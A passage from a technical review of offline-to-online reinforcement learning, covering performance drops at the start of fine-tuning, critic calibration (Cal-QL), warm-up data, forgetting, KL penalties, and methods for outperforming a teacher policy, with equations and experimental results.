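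On tool_hang, the learner averaged 70% success over the first 300,000 steps with this limit and 0% without it. Both versions ended at about 90%, so the limit improved only early performance there. It made little difference to early or final performance on a kitchen task and an insertion task. Demonstrations still mattered, since the final success rate on tool_hang was 65% with the limit but no demonstrations in the training batches.

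Three rival methods with equally good starting policies also fell to zero on tool_hang before recovering. Two of them leave the pretrained network unchanged and train a second component that steers or edits its actions, and that component can make the behaviour worse.

### Estimates that are too low

A critic that has already learned from offline data can cause a drop for a different reason. In offline learning, a critic's guess for an action missing from the data may be far too high, and no new attempt will correct it. Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, deals with this by adding a penalty to the usual Bellman error:

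$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here D is the dataset and π the policy being trained. Minimising the first term lowers the estimates for actions the policy would choose, and minimising the second raises the estimates for recorded actions. The resulting policy can be good even if the estimates are all far below the true values, because choosing the best action only requires ranking the actions correctly.

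New data upset the critic's ranking of actions. Suppose the policy's usual action is truly worth 10, but the critic estimates it at 2. While exploring, the learner tries an action worth 4. The critic's estimate for that action rises to 4, so the policy switches to it. Performance stays lower until further attempts at the original action raise its estimate above 4. By then, the learner has used its online samples to return to its starting performance.

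*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) reports this pattern in CQL on a simulated pick-and-place task. CQL's average value estimate was far below the true value after offline training and jumped when online training began. The policy's success rate collapsed, then recovered while the estimates moved to the right scale.

Their remedy is to put a floor under the estimates, at the value of some reference policy μ that is easy to evaluate. They call a critic for the policy π calibrated with respect to μ if, in every state of the dataset,

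$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\;\ge\;V^{\mu}(s)$$

In the example, a reference policy worth 6 would keep the estimate for the usual action at 6 or more. Trying the action worth 4 then changes nothing, because 4 is below 6. An action worth 7 could still replace the usual one, so this lower bound limits the damage but doesn't always prevent it.

The method, called Cal-QL, changes one line of CQL. In the first term of the penalty, it replaces the estimate with the larger of the estimate and the reference value:

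$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[\max\big(Q(s,a),\,V^{\mu}(s)\big)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

If the estimate is 8 and the reference value is 6, lowering the estimate still reduces the penalty. Once the estimate reaches 6, the larger of the two stays at 6 however low the estimate goes, so the penalty no longer pushes the estimate down. The reference is usually the policy that produced the data, and its value can be calculated by adding up the rewards that followed each recorded state. A neural network trained to predict those sums worked about as well in the kitchen tasks. With neural networks, the estimate stays at or above the reference value only on average, not in every state.

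Nakamoto and colleagues also analyse the learner's regret, the total reward it gives up compared with the optimal policy over K rounds of online training. With s₀ for the first state of an episode and Q_k and π_k for the critic and policy in round k, the regret splits into two sums:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[V^*(s_0)-\max_a Q_k(s_0,a)\big]+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\max_a Q_k(s_0,a)-V^{\pi_k}(s_0)\big]$$

The first sum is large when the critic's estimates are too low, and the second when they are too high. If the best possible value is 10 and the floor is 6, each term of the first sum is at most 4. If the critic is also conservative, the terms of the second sum are at most zero, so the learner loses at most 4 per round. With an estimate of 2 and no floor, the same argument allows a loss of 8. Their theorem makes this precise. Its guarantee is tighter than that of earlier work on learning from mixed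 offline and online data if the reference is near-optimal, and the same if the reference is poor but has broad coverage.

In 2023 experiments, Cal-QL had the best final score on 9 of 11 simulated tasks, which included mazes, a kitchen and a robot hand. Its average score rose from 44 to 90 out of 100 during online training, while CQL's rose from 42 to 71. In a task where the hand has to turn a pen, CQL fell from 55 to 13 and Cal-QL rose from 79 to 99. When CQL's penalty was switched off after offline training, the average score fell from 42 to 29 instead of rising to 71.

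Cal-QL's advantage over plain CQL depends on the dataset's coverage. Nakamoto and colleagues built a maze dataset in which a scripted controller always walked from the same start to the same goal. On this narrow dataset, CQL's value estimates were much too low, and its performance dropped when online training began and never recovered. Cal-QL's performance did not drop. On a diverse dataset for a maze of the same size, the two methods performed equally well because CQL's estimates were already above the reference values, so Cal-QL's floor almost never took effect.

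### When the old data are gone

Cal-QL keeps training on the offline data after online learning begins. Zhou and colleagues tested it and other methods when the offline data has to be discarded, for example because the dataset is too large. On kitchen-partial, in which a simulated arm has to complete several kitchen tasks in one episode, the performance of CQL and another offline method, IQL, fell to nearly 0% and never recovered. Cal-QL's performance fell and recovered, but struggled to improve on its pretrained level.

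Zhou and colleagues trace the failure to the update targets. The policy's first online episodes contain states and actions that differ slightly from those in the dataset, and conservative training has made the estimates for unfamiliar actions very low. The Bellman update uses these estimates to compute its targets. Suppose a familiar action with an estimate of 8 leads to a state where the next action is unfamiliar and has an estimate of 1. With no immediate reward and γ = 0.95, the target is 0.95. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate falls from 8 to 7.3 after one update and to 1.8 after twenty. The action before it then receives a target of about 1.7, and the error spreads to earlier actions in the episode. Zhou and colleagues call this a "downward spiral". If the learner also keeps the conservative penalty, the estimates for untried actions fall further.

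Calibration helps less here because it only raises the critic's starting estimates, and the new updates can lower them again. Zhou and colleagues trained with 25%, 10%, 5% or no offline data in each batch. The critic's error on the offline data grew as that share fell, while its error on the new data stayed small. By the time its estimates recovered, the policy had already changed.

Warm-Start RL lets the frozen pretrained policy act for 5,000 steps before any training and stores the results in the replay buffer. It then trains the actor and the critic with an ordinary online algorithm, without a conservative penalty. The stored episodes contain the rewards the pretrained policy actually gets in the states it visits, so the critic has accurate data to learn from before the policy changes. Without the 5,000 steps, the learner did worse or varied much more between runs in all three environments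 tested, and its value estimates became far too low. Filling the buffer with the same number of offline transitions was less effective than collecting new ones.

Warm-Start RL still showed an initial drop, but it recovered quickly. When a real robot arm had to insert a block with pegs into matching holes, the pretrained policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After 11 minutes of warm-up and 7 minutes of training, it succeeded in all 20. A learner that began with the same offline data but no pretraining had not succeeded once after 50 minutes.

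A warm-up works best when the pretrained policy is better than the data it came from. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compared a warm-up with keeping the offline method's conservative constraints during online training. The warm-up did better in 27 of the 32 settings where the policy clearly outperformed the dataset's average, and the constraints did better only where the policy was already close to optimal. In a representative setting where the policy was much worse than the data, the warm-up did not stop the critic's estimates for the old data from diverging during the first 100,000 steps.

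The actor can lose its skill even if the critic is sound. *Freeze, Don't Clone* attributes the collapse that follows continued cloning to a loop in which the policy narrows towards its own recent behaviour, its actions become less varied, and the critic gets less useful experience to correct it with. Making the cloning loss ten times weaker or stronger did not prevent the collapse. On two simulated tasks, moving cubes and playing football with a four-legged robot, learners that stopped cloning at once finished with 85% and 71% success, compared with 40% and 19% for those that never stopped.

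Storing 25,000 transitions from the pretrained policy before training prevented the worst failures, but freezing the cloned policy gave much better results. Freezing is not enough for every kind of policy. With a simple Gaussian policy, which spreads its actions around a single peak in each state, performance collapsed whether or not cloning continued.

### Skills that fade without practice

A policy can also lose a skill in states it isn't visiting. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, divide a task into "close" states, which the agent sees from the first episode, and "far" states, which it can reach only after getting through the close ones. Updates on the close states change weights that the far states share, so a policy that was good in the far states can lose that ability before reaching them.

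This happens in two situations. In the first, the pretrained policy knows the later part of the task but not the beginning. For example, a robot may know how to pick up an object but not how to open the drawer that contains it. In the second, the policy is a slightly inaccurate copy of an expert that knows the whole task, and small errors near the start keep it from reaching the later states.

In one experiment, a robot arm had to complete four tasks in order: hammering in a nail, pushing an object, unplugging a peg, and pushing an object around a wall. The starting policy could already do the last two. With ordinary fine-tuning, it forgot them while learning the first two, and it did no better than a policy trained from scratch. When it was also trained to keep matching the pretrained policy's actions on stored states from the last two tasks, it completed all four in 80% of attempts.

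A policy can fail at a task even when it has lost only part of its original skill. In the wall-pushing task, the fine-tuned policy still gave a high probability to some of the right actions after 100,000 steps, but its success rate was already zero. If a task needs 20 correct actions in a row, cutting the chance of each from 99% to 90% lowers the success rate from 82% to 12%.

The game NetHack is an example of the second situation. Wołczyk and colleagues started from a network cloned from 115 billion steps of play by AutoAscend, a rule-based program. The clone scored about 5,000 points but rarely left the first level of the dungeon, though AutoAscend regularly did. Plain fine-tuning made the clone worse, and it did not recover. Adding kickstarting, which penalises the learner for differing from the pretrained policy in the states it currently visits, raised the score to more than 10,000.

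The best way to protect the pretrained policy's skills depended on where that policy was already good. Kickstarting failed completely on the four-part robot task because it also made the learner imitate the pretrained policy in the early stages of the task, which that policy had never learned. Rehearsal on stored states left the learner free to change its behaviour in those stages. Even in NetHack, kickstarting struggled to preserve the skill of solving a box-pushing puzzle deep in the dungeon, because early episodes never reached the puzzle. Rehearsal on the expert's recordings kept training the learner on it.

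### The cost of holding on to the old policy

A KL penalty protects the starting policy more directly. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a result from Video PreTraining, a 2022 OpenAI project that trained a model to play Minecraft. When the researchers removed the KL penalty, training made some progress and then collapsed.

In 2026, Palenicek and colleagues tested XQCfD on 11 simulated manipulation tasks with sparse rewards. The method clones an expert, pretrains the critic on the same demonstrations, and penalises the actor for moving away from the clone. Performance showed little visible drop when online training began. On six of the tasks, removing the penalty made the learner lose the cloned skill completely and fail to learn the task. On the other five, the clone's success rate was already low, so the learner had less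 skill to lose.

The penalty has a drawback, which is that it restrains the policy whether the critic's estimates are right or wrong. In the earlier example, the critic's estimate is 2 for the usual action and 4 for a new one. Suppose the starting policy chooses them 95% and 5% of the time. With a penalty of strength β = 2, the learner's best response is to choose the new action 13% of the time, compared with 74% when β = 0.5. The stronger penalty prevents a bad switch if the estimate of 2 is far too low, but it delays a good switch if both estimates are accurate.

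Palenicek and colleagues found that weaker penalties caused a larger initial drop but allowed more improvement later, while strong ones slowed learning when the clone was weak. On two tasks where the clone succeeded only 20% to 30% of the time, they chose a weaker penalty and accepted a small drop. But their method soon had little or no advantage over a learner that started from a random policy with the same demonstrations in its replay buffer. All their clones came from expert demonstrations, and they kept the strength of the penalty fixed throughout training, though they suggest adjusting it as learning proceeds. Wołczyk and colleagues similarly warn that protecting old skills can stop the learner from improving if the pretrained policy is sub-optimal.

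The KL penalty can also hold the learner to actions that nobody demonstrated, because a cloned network still outputs an action in states outside the demonstrations, and that action may be arbitrary. Palenicek and colleagues therefore used a network whose output spreads out over all actions in states unlike its training data. In those states, the penalty only encourages the learner to vary its actions, so it can explore. This made fine-tuning clearly more stable than with a standard network on 6 of the 11 tasks.

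## Which is worth keeping: the policy, its value function or its data?

Cal-QL and Warm-Start RL are designed to keep an inherited critic usable once online training begins. Dong and colleagues tested whether a learner needs to inherit a critic, using six simulated robot-arm tasks. Three of them (lifting a block, moving a can and fitting a tool over a square peg) give a reward only on completion. In the other three (arranging coloured cubes, working through a sequence of objects such as drawers and windows, and solving a puzzle of lights), the reward depends on how many subtasks remain.

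For each task, the researchers cloned a starting policy from 10 to 100 expert demonstrations, then compared a pretrained critic with a randomly initialized one. Pretraining the critic helped little or not at all, and sometimes made performance worse. When it gave a modest early lead, that lead disappeared as training continued. Pretraining still didn't help when the learner made 20 updates per step instead of one, or when the researchers switched to a second algorithm, RLPD.

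Their main algorithm was EXPO, short for Expressive Policy Optimization, and its design matters for interpreting the result. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EXPO*, designed it for diffusion and flow-matching policies, which build each action through a chain of small steps. Training such a policy to raise the critic's estimates means sending a signal back through the whole chain, which is unstable. EXPO therefore trains this base policy only by imitation, and a second, much smaller network learns to edit its actions. Each edit has to lie between −β and β. In every state, EXPO samples N actions aᵢ from the base policy, adds an edit âᵢ to each, and picks the candidate with the highest estimate:

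$$a^*=\arg\max_{a\,\in\,\{a_1,\,a_1+\hat a_1,\,\dots,\,a_N,\,a_N+\hat a_N\}}Q(s,a),\qquad \hat a_i\in[-\beta,\beta]$$

With N = 8, the critic chooses among 16 candidates. The learner takes the chosen action and uses the same rule to pick the next action in its Bellman targets, so the critic learns the values of the improved policy. During online training, the base policy keeps imitating the data, including the learner's new episodes, so its actions can gradually change too.

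### What the pretrained critic gets wrong

To see how well a critic ranks actions, Dong and colleagues used a measure called preference accuracy. In each test state sᵢ, they took one action from the starting policy and one from a reference agent that solved the task almost every time. They then counted how often the critic gave the reference action the higher estimate:

$$\text{preference accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[Q(s_i,a_i^{\text{ref}})>Q(s_i,a_i^{\text{base}})\big]$$

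A critic that prefers the reference action in 60 of 100 states scores 60%. Scores are averaged over ten separately trained reference critics to reduce the influence of any single one. Only the critic's ranking of actions matters, so adding the same constant to all its estimates doesn't change the score.

To rule out a weak starting policy as the cause of a poor ranking, Dong and colleagues trained a starting policy to nearly 100% success and trained its critic until the estimates stopped changing. This critic's ranking was close to that of the critic learned online but not the same. The difference may come from speed, since discounting gives a slow policy lower values than the optimal ones even if it always succeeds.

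Dong and colleagues tried to address wrong-target bias by improving the policy during pretraining, so that the critic would learn the values of a better one. They trained EXPO's edit policy offline, trained a separate one-step policy to raise the critic's estimates while staying close to the starting policy, and adjusted the starting policy directly with the critic's gradients. None of these methods improved the final success rate or the preference accuracy. Dong and colleagues conclude that the learner needs online data.

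### Collecting data with several policies

Online data from a single policy may still cover too narrow a range of actions. Dong and colleagues trained three policies separately on the same data, and their pooled actions covered a wider range.

Initialization via Policy Ensemble (IPE) trains N extra policies on the same demonstrations as the starting policy, using different random seeds or different subsets of the data. All N + 1 policies then act in the environment, and their episodes fill the replay buffer before online training begins. With N = 0, this is an ordinary warm-up. The extra policies don't have to be better than the starting policy, because their purpose is to give the critic data on what happens after slightly different actions.

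Fine-tuning with IPE performed on average 1.26 times as well as fine-tuning with a plainly pretrained critic, and it also outperformed fine-tuning with a random critic. Using more policies generally improved performance, even with the same total number of episodes, and five extra policies gave the best result. IPE requires collecting between 20 and 200 extra episodes per task, which takes time and supervision on a real robot.

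*S3AC* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason, compared a critic pretrained on answers from the initial model with one pretrained on answers from models of different strengths. Among answers longer than 24,000 tokens, 5% of the initial model's were correct, compared with 62% after 1,600 training steps. A critic pretrained only on the initial model's answers therefore had few examples of long, correct answers. The critic with broader data predicted rewards better early on, and the language model trained with it improved faster and performed better by the end. But the two critics also received different amounts of data, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

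In *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) studied learners that keep the starting policy frozen and add a small learned correction to its actions. Warm-up data collected by the starting policy alone worked as well as, or better than, data collected with several kinds of added exploration. The researchers argue that the critic mainly has to be accurate near the frozen policy's actions. EXPO's edits are small too, but its base policy keeps learning, so its critic may need to be accurate over a wider range of actions.

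The evidence from Dong and colleagues is limited to small policies and expert demonstrations. Most of their experiments used EXPO, and they did not test on-policy methods. They also drew half of each batch from the offline data throughout online training, so the learner that started with a random critic could still learn from the data used to pretrain a critic.

### Why the random critic did no harm

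When Uchendu and colleagues gave a skilled actor a random critic, the actor's performance decayed. EXPO's limit on edits may explain why this did not happen in Dong and colleagues' experiments. Suppose again that the gripper has to land within 1 cm of the block's centre. If the base policy lands within 3 mm of the centre and an edit can move the landing point by up to 5 mm, the gripper lands at most 8 mm off, even if a random critic always rates the leftmost option highest. The grip still holds, so the learner keeps collecting successful episodes from which the critic can learn. Without a limit, the gripper could drift until it missed, as in the earlier example.

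Dong and colleagues explain their original EXPO results in essentially this way. On 12 tasks, EXPO showed no large initial drop in performance, even though its critic and edit policy both started with random weights. They did not repeat the runs with the same policy, critic and data but no limit on the edits, so it is an inference that the limit makes the random critic harmless. Other experiments suggest that the limit is only part of the explanation.

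Ma and colleagues also started with a random critic, and found that small corrections alone were not enough. Without data from the starting policy in the replay buffer, the learner failed completely on the hardest task, inserting a peg, and learned slowly on the two easier ones. The critic's error on the starting policy's actions fell briefly, then grew rapidly. With this warm-up data, the error dropped quickly and stayed low. The researchers chose 20,000 transitions as their default.

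Pretraining the critic before the corrections began did not help and often slowed learning. The cause was the entropy term in soft actor-critic, which rewards a policy for varying its actions. The correction network starts out almost deterministic, so this term is a large penalty, about ten times the size of the task reward. The critic therefore learned the penalty instead of the value of the task. Removing the term during pretraining avoided this, but then the critic learned a different target from the one used afterwards.

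The quality of the base policy matters too. In *OGPO*, Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues (2026) ran EXPO without offline data, starting from policies that succeeded at most half the time. EXPO did well on robot-hand tasks, where the base policy needed only small corrections, but it was poor or unstable on kitchen tasks and most arm tasks. With offline data, it could do well on those tasks too. In the original EXPO experiments, discarding the data made little difference on two easier arm tasks, but the pretrained policy had first collected as many episodes as the discarded dataset contained.

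A limit on edits is also not strictly necessary. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* trains the actor directly against a new critic, with only a penalty for moving away from the cloned policy. The new critic first gets 10,000 warm-up updates on the offline data, which take about 30 seconds. On five groups of simulated tasks, this matched or beat keeping the pretrained critic. In a puzzle of lights, one algorithm finished with about 70% success using the new critic and less than 40% using the pretrained one. On three Robomimic tasks, the new critic gave no consistent gain, and training could be unstable without the warm-up.

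In all these cases, the learner that coped with a random critic had something keeping its actions near the starting policy and useful data to correct the critic. No experiment here measures how much each contributed. Patil and colleagues tested a third protection, ignoring the critic where it is uncertain. Their method trains the whole policy against several critic networks and updates it towards or away from an action only if all the networks agree on whether that action is better than average. This made the initial drop much smaller.

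### When a pretrained critic helps

The policy was clearly worth keeping in the 2024 experiments of Zhou and colleagues, who compared Warm-Start RL with and without each inherited part. On the kitchen tasks, starting from the pretrained policy was crucial for learning quickly. Starting from the pretrained critic made no difference on some groups of tasks but sped up learning in mazes. They think the critic helped in mazes because those datasets covered many more states and actions, so it learned more from them.

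Two other differences may explain why the critic was more useful to Zhou and colleagues than to Dong and colleagues. Warm-Start RL discards the offline data, so only the critic can keep information about the actions that did badly. Zhou and colleagues also used mostly sub-optimal and varied datasets, while Dong and colleagues used expert demonstrations, which contain few bad actions.

On-policy learners also seem to benefit from a pretrained critic. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) tested PPO, an on-policy algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. Pretraining the actor reduced the data needed on average, and pretraining the critic as well reduced it further.

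*Pretraining in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Locomotion* (2025) reports the same pattern for a four-legged robot learning to climb. Pretraining only the actor shortened training by 11% for climbing up and 35% for climbing down. Pretraining only the critic shortened it by 1% and 22%, and pretraining both shortened it by 16% and 42%. Final performance hardly changed.

The difference may come from what each critic estimates. An on-policy learner's critic estimates the value of the current policy, which is initially the starting policy. A pretrained critic therefore has the right target at first and can follow the policy as it changes. EXPO's critic learns the value of choosing the best of 16 candidates, which differs from the starting policy's value from the first update.

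### Keeping the data and discarding the policy

RLPD (Reinforcement Learning with Prior Data), introduced by Ball, Smith and colleagues in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023), keeps only the data. It starts with a random actor and critic and makes three changes to soft actor-critic. One is to draw half of every training batch from the offline data and half from the learner's new experience.

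Simply loading the old data into the replay buffer works less well when there is a lot of it. If the buffer holds a million old transitions and 50,000 new ones, only about 5% of a random batch is new. In one running task with plentiful data of medium quality, this method gave a good start but limited later improvement. Drawing half of each batch from the old data and half from the new avoided the problem, and the exact proportion did not matter much.

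The second change prevents the critic from giving very high estimates to actions missing from the data. Ball and colleagues apply layer normalization, which rescales the outputs of a network layer to a standard size. If ψ(s, a) is the normalized output of the layer before last, scaled to a length of at most 1, and w holds the weights of the last layer, then

$$|Q(s,a)|=\big|w^{\top}\mathrm{relu}(\psi(s,a))\big|\le\|w\|\,\|\psi(s,a)\|\le\|w\|$$

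Here relu replaces negative numbers with zero. The size of an action's estimate cannot exceed the length of w, however unusual the action is. Unlike a conservative penalty, this bound doesn't push down the estimates for new actions, so the learner can still explore them. The third change is to make many updates per step with ten critics. Each target uses either the lower estimate from a random pair of critics or one critic's estimate.

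In 2023 tests on 21 simulated tasks, RLPD matched or beat the best earlier method for each group. The earlier methods often performed better at first because they had pretrained, but RLPD caught up after roughly 10,000 online steps. In the most demanding test, Ball and colleagues gave RLPD only 22 human demonstrations for robot-hand tasks, and it still did better than earlier methods that had the full dataset. Without layer normalization, it made no progress on any of the robot-hand tasks.

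This success raised the question of why anyone should pretrain a policy. A year later, Zhou and colleagues found that Warm-Start RL, which keeps the policy and critic but not the data, usually learned faster than RLPD. In their peg-insertion task on a real robot, a learner built on RLPD got stuck in positions the dataset did not cover, or hovered over the holes without inserting the pegs.

### A rule for choosing

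Li and colleagues found that Warm-Start RL did much better than RLPD in a large maze, but much worse when a robot hand had to move a ball. They attribute the difference to whether the pretrained policy or the data was stronger, and argue that a learner should protect the stronger one. They measure the policy's strength by its average return, J(π₀), and the data's strength by the average return of the recorded episodes, J(π_D).

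They describe a training run with two quantities. Stability is how far the learner's performance falls below the stronger of the two starting points, and plasticity is the gap between its best and worst performance during training:

$$\text{stability}=\min_n J(\pi_n)-\max\big(J(\pi_0),J(\pi_D)\big),\qquad \text{plasticity}=\max_n J(\pi_n)-\min_n J(\pi_n)$$

Suppose the policy succeeds 50% of the time, the recorded episodes succeed 30% of the time, and the learner drops to 20% before rising to 90%. Its stability is −0.3 and its plasticity is 0.7. Adding both to the starting level of 0.5 gives the learner's best success rate, 0.9.

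This sum holds whatever happens in training, so it can't be evidence for the theory. Plasticity also includes recovering lost performance, so a learner that drops from 50% to zero and climbs back to 50% has a plasticity of 0.5 without having improved. The term means something different here from the plasticity of a network.

Li and colleagues tested the rule's predictions on 21 pairs of a task and a dataset, covering simulated running, mazes, robot hands and kitchens. They pretrained on each pair in three ways, using Cal-QL, ReBRAC (another offline method), or behaviour cloning followed by training a critic for the clone. This gave 63 settings, each run with ten random seeds.

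In each setting, they compared the better of two methods that protect the policy with the better of two that keep the data. The policy-based methods were a warm-up and continued offline constraints. The data-based methods both drew half of each batch from the offline data, and one of them also reset the pretrained networks to random weights, much like RLPD. The numbers of settings with each outcome were:

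| Better after fine-tuning | Policy stronger | About equal | Data stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-based method | 24 | 2 | 1 |
| No clear difference | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Data-based method | 2 | 4 | 19 |

The rule agreed with the result in 45 of the 63 settings (71%) and contradicted it in 3. Always choosing the policy-based method would have been right in 27 settings (43%). The rule agreed least often where the policy and the data were about equal, in only 2 of 8 settings, although the differences there were mostly small.

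Where the data were stronger, resetting the networks did better than keeping the pretrained weights in 13 of 23 settings. A weak starting policy can therefore be worse than none if good data are available. Li and colleagues also tried basing the choice on the critic's value estimates instead of actual returns. That rule agreed with the results only 51% of the time and contradicted them in 30% of settings.

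A dataset with a low average return can still contain useful data, however. If it has 10 perfect demonstrations and 90 failures, its average success rate is 10%. A policy that succeeds 20% of the time would count as stronger, even though it may have failed to learn the solutions in those demonstrations. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out coverage, which they consider a secondary factor and plan to add.

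## Can the learner become better than its teacher?

Li and colleagues advise protecting whichever is stronger, the starting policy or the data. Doing so keeps the learner from performing worse than what it inherited. To do better than the starting policy, the learner has to act differently in at least some states and needs a way to tell which changes will help. Papers on this question usually call the starting policy a teacher, expert, reference or oracle, and most assume that the learner can still run that policy or has an estimate of its values.

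### One round of improvement

If the learner knows the teacher's exact values Q^π, it can take the highest-valued action in every state. The policy improvement theorem guarantees that this greedy policy π′ has at least as high an expected return as the teacher from every state, so V^π′(s) ≥ V^π(s).

The proof takes a few lines. The teacher's value in a state is an average over the actions it might take, so it can't exceed the value of the best action. One greedy action, with the teacher acting afterwards, therefore earns at least as much as the teacher alone. The same argument applies in the next state, so a second greedy action cannot hurt either, and so on. If greedy actions produce the rewards r₀, r₁, … and the states s₁, s₂, …, then

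$$V^{\pi}(s_0)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_0+\gamma V^{\pi}(s_1)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2V^{\pi}(s_2)\big]\;\le\;\cdots\;\le\;V^{\pi'}(s_0)$$

After n steps the teacher's values count only with weight γⁿ, which shrinks to zero.

Scherrer and Geist (2018), in *Policy Search*, use an identity that also gives the size of the gain:

$$V^{\pi'}(s_0)-V^{\pi}(s_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big(Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)-V^{\pi}(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

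The term in the inner brackets is the advantage of an action, meaning how much better it is than the teacher's average behaviour in that state. The new policy improves on the teacher by the advantages it collects along its own route. In the two-state task from earlier, the teacher's value is 0.97 in S and 0.4 in M. The greedy policy chooses "take" in S, with an advantage of 0.03, and "go" in M, with an advantage of 3.6. But "take" ends the episode, so the policy never reaches M and gains only 0.03 from S, compared with 2.63 for the best policy.

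This is why the theorem gives only a one-step improvement. Q^π is the return from taking one different action and then following the teacher, so "continue" keeps its low value of 0.36 until the learner has the values of the greedy policy. A policy that is greedy with respect to its own values is optimal, so repeating the process eventually leads to the best policy, at least in a small task with exact values. But each round after the first needs accurate values for a policy that has never acted before, and the teacher can't supply them.

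### Letting the teacher finish the episode

A learner rarely has exact values, but it can measure them if it can run the teacher. Ross and Bagnell (2014) built an imitation method, AggreVaTe, on this idea in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*. They were dissatisfied with methods that only count how often the learner disagrees with the expert. For example, if a learner driving along the edge of a cliff goes straight off, the expert's only remaining choice is to go straight, which is very easy to copy. A method that minimises disagreement may therefore learn to drive off the cliff.

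In each episode of AggreVaTe, the learner acts until a randomly chosen time, tries one action, and hands control to the expert for the rest of the episode. The algorithm records the state, the time, the action and the total cost that followed. After each round of episodes, it adds these records to those from earlier rounds and trains a new policy to choose actions with low recorded cost. An action that sends the car over the edge now has a high cost, no matter how closely the learner agrees with the expert during the fall.

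Let J be the expected total cost over T steps. After many rounds, the best policy π̂ satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi_{\text{expert}})+T\,\epsilon_{\text{class}}$$

Here ε_class measures how far, on average per step, the policies the learner can represent fall short of the best action, as judged by the expert's values. With 100 steps and an ε_class of 0.01, the learner's total cost is at most 1 higher than the expert's. If the learner can represent any policy, it can achieve the one-step improvement, but no more.

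The method can fail when the expert is much better than any policy the learner can represent. Ross and Bagnell give the example of two roads to the same goal, a short one between cliffs and a long, safe one. The expert drives the short road without trouble, so turning onto it looks better in the records, but a clumsier learner falls off. The expert's values are the wrong target because they overestimate how well the learner would do.

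### When the teacher is weak

A guarantee of doing nearly as well as the teacher is worth little if the teacher is bad. Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, point out that the user could have kept the old system. Their method, LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search), changes which policy finishes the episode after the learner tries an action. The teacher, called the reference policy, finishes it with probability β, and otherwise the learner's current policy does.

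The two-state task shows why this helps. Suppose the learner has already found that "go" is best in M. If the teacher always finishes, "continue" still looks worth 0.36, and the learner keeps choosing "take". If the learner finishes half the time, "continue" averages 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.5 × 3.6 = 1.98, which is more than the 1 for "take".

The guarantee combines two comparisons. With J now standing for expected loss and π̄ for the average of the policies learned over N rounds,

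$$\beta\big(J(\bar\pi)-J(\pi^{\text{ref}})\big)+(1-\beta)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(J(\bar\pi)-\min_{\pi}\mathbb{E}\big[Q^{\bar\pi}(s_t,\pi)\big]\Big)\;\le\;T\,\delta_N$$

The first term compares the learner with the reference. The second, which is never negative, adds up what the learner could gain by changing its decision at a single step t and then carrying on as before. If the right-hand side is close to zero and the reference is good, both terms have to be small. If the reference is very poor, the first term can be very negative and the second can be large, but then the learner is already far better than the reference. The result holds however good or bad the reference is. Its main weakness is that δ_N may not shrink to zero even with unlimited data, because one action has to suit both possible ways of finishing the episode.

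Chang and colleagues tested this in 2015 on a parser that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence one decision at a time. They used three references: an optimal one, a sub-optimal one that acts well only when the right choice is obvious, and one that picks an arbitrary legal action every time. The learner made the first decisions in each case, and the scores are the percentage of words that the parser attached to the correct parent:

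| Who finishes | Optimal reference | Sub-optimal reference | Arbitrary reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the reference | 90.7 | 87.1 | 75.8 |
| Reference or learner, equal odds | 90.5 | 90.2 | 89.4 |
| Always the learner | 86.9 | 86.8 | 87.5 |

Mixing barely lowered scores when the reference was optimal and raised them by nearly 14 points when it was arbitrary. With the arbitrary reference, scores were 65 to 69 when the reference also made the first decisions. A learner trained that way sees only the states that the reference reaches, so it gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

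However, the guarantee does not limit how long learning takes. Chang and colleagues also proved that a learner that starts from a poor policy can need exponentially many updates to reach even a local optimum, meaning a policy that no single change improves. In their construction, a policy makes T choices between two actions, and each choice depends only on the step number. A policy is then a string of T zeros and ones, and a single change flips one digit. The learner knows the exact cost of every neighbouring string, which is unrealistic, and moves to the best one. Even so, for some cost functions it needs on the order of 2^T moves, where 2^T is about a million for 20 choices. One can picture a long path through the strings on which each policy has just one better neighbour, the next one on the path.

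This is a worst case, and the construction fails for some losses, such as the number of wrong decisions, where each correction helps regardless of the others. The policies in the construction are also unusually limited, because the only part of the state they use is the time.

Scherrer and Geist give a more encouraging result about local optima. Let ν be the distribution of states where training episodes begin, and let C be the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state and how often training begins there. If C is finite and the learner can represent every policy, any exact local optimum of the average value over ν is globally optimal. If the learner can represent only some policies, or reaches only an approximate local optimum, the possible loss grows in proportion to C.

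In the two-state task, suppose every episode begins in S and the learner always chooses "take" in S and "stop" in M. Choosing "continue" in S slightly more often lowers its return, because it then stops in M and earns nothing. Choosing "go" in M slightly more often doesn't change the return, because the learner never reaches M. The policy is therefore a local optimum with a return of 1, although the best return is 3.6. Here C is infinite. Starting some episodes in M, the shortcut described earlier, makes C finite and removes the bad local optimum.

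### Planning several steps ahead

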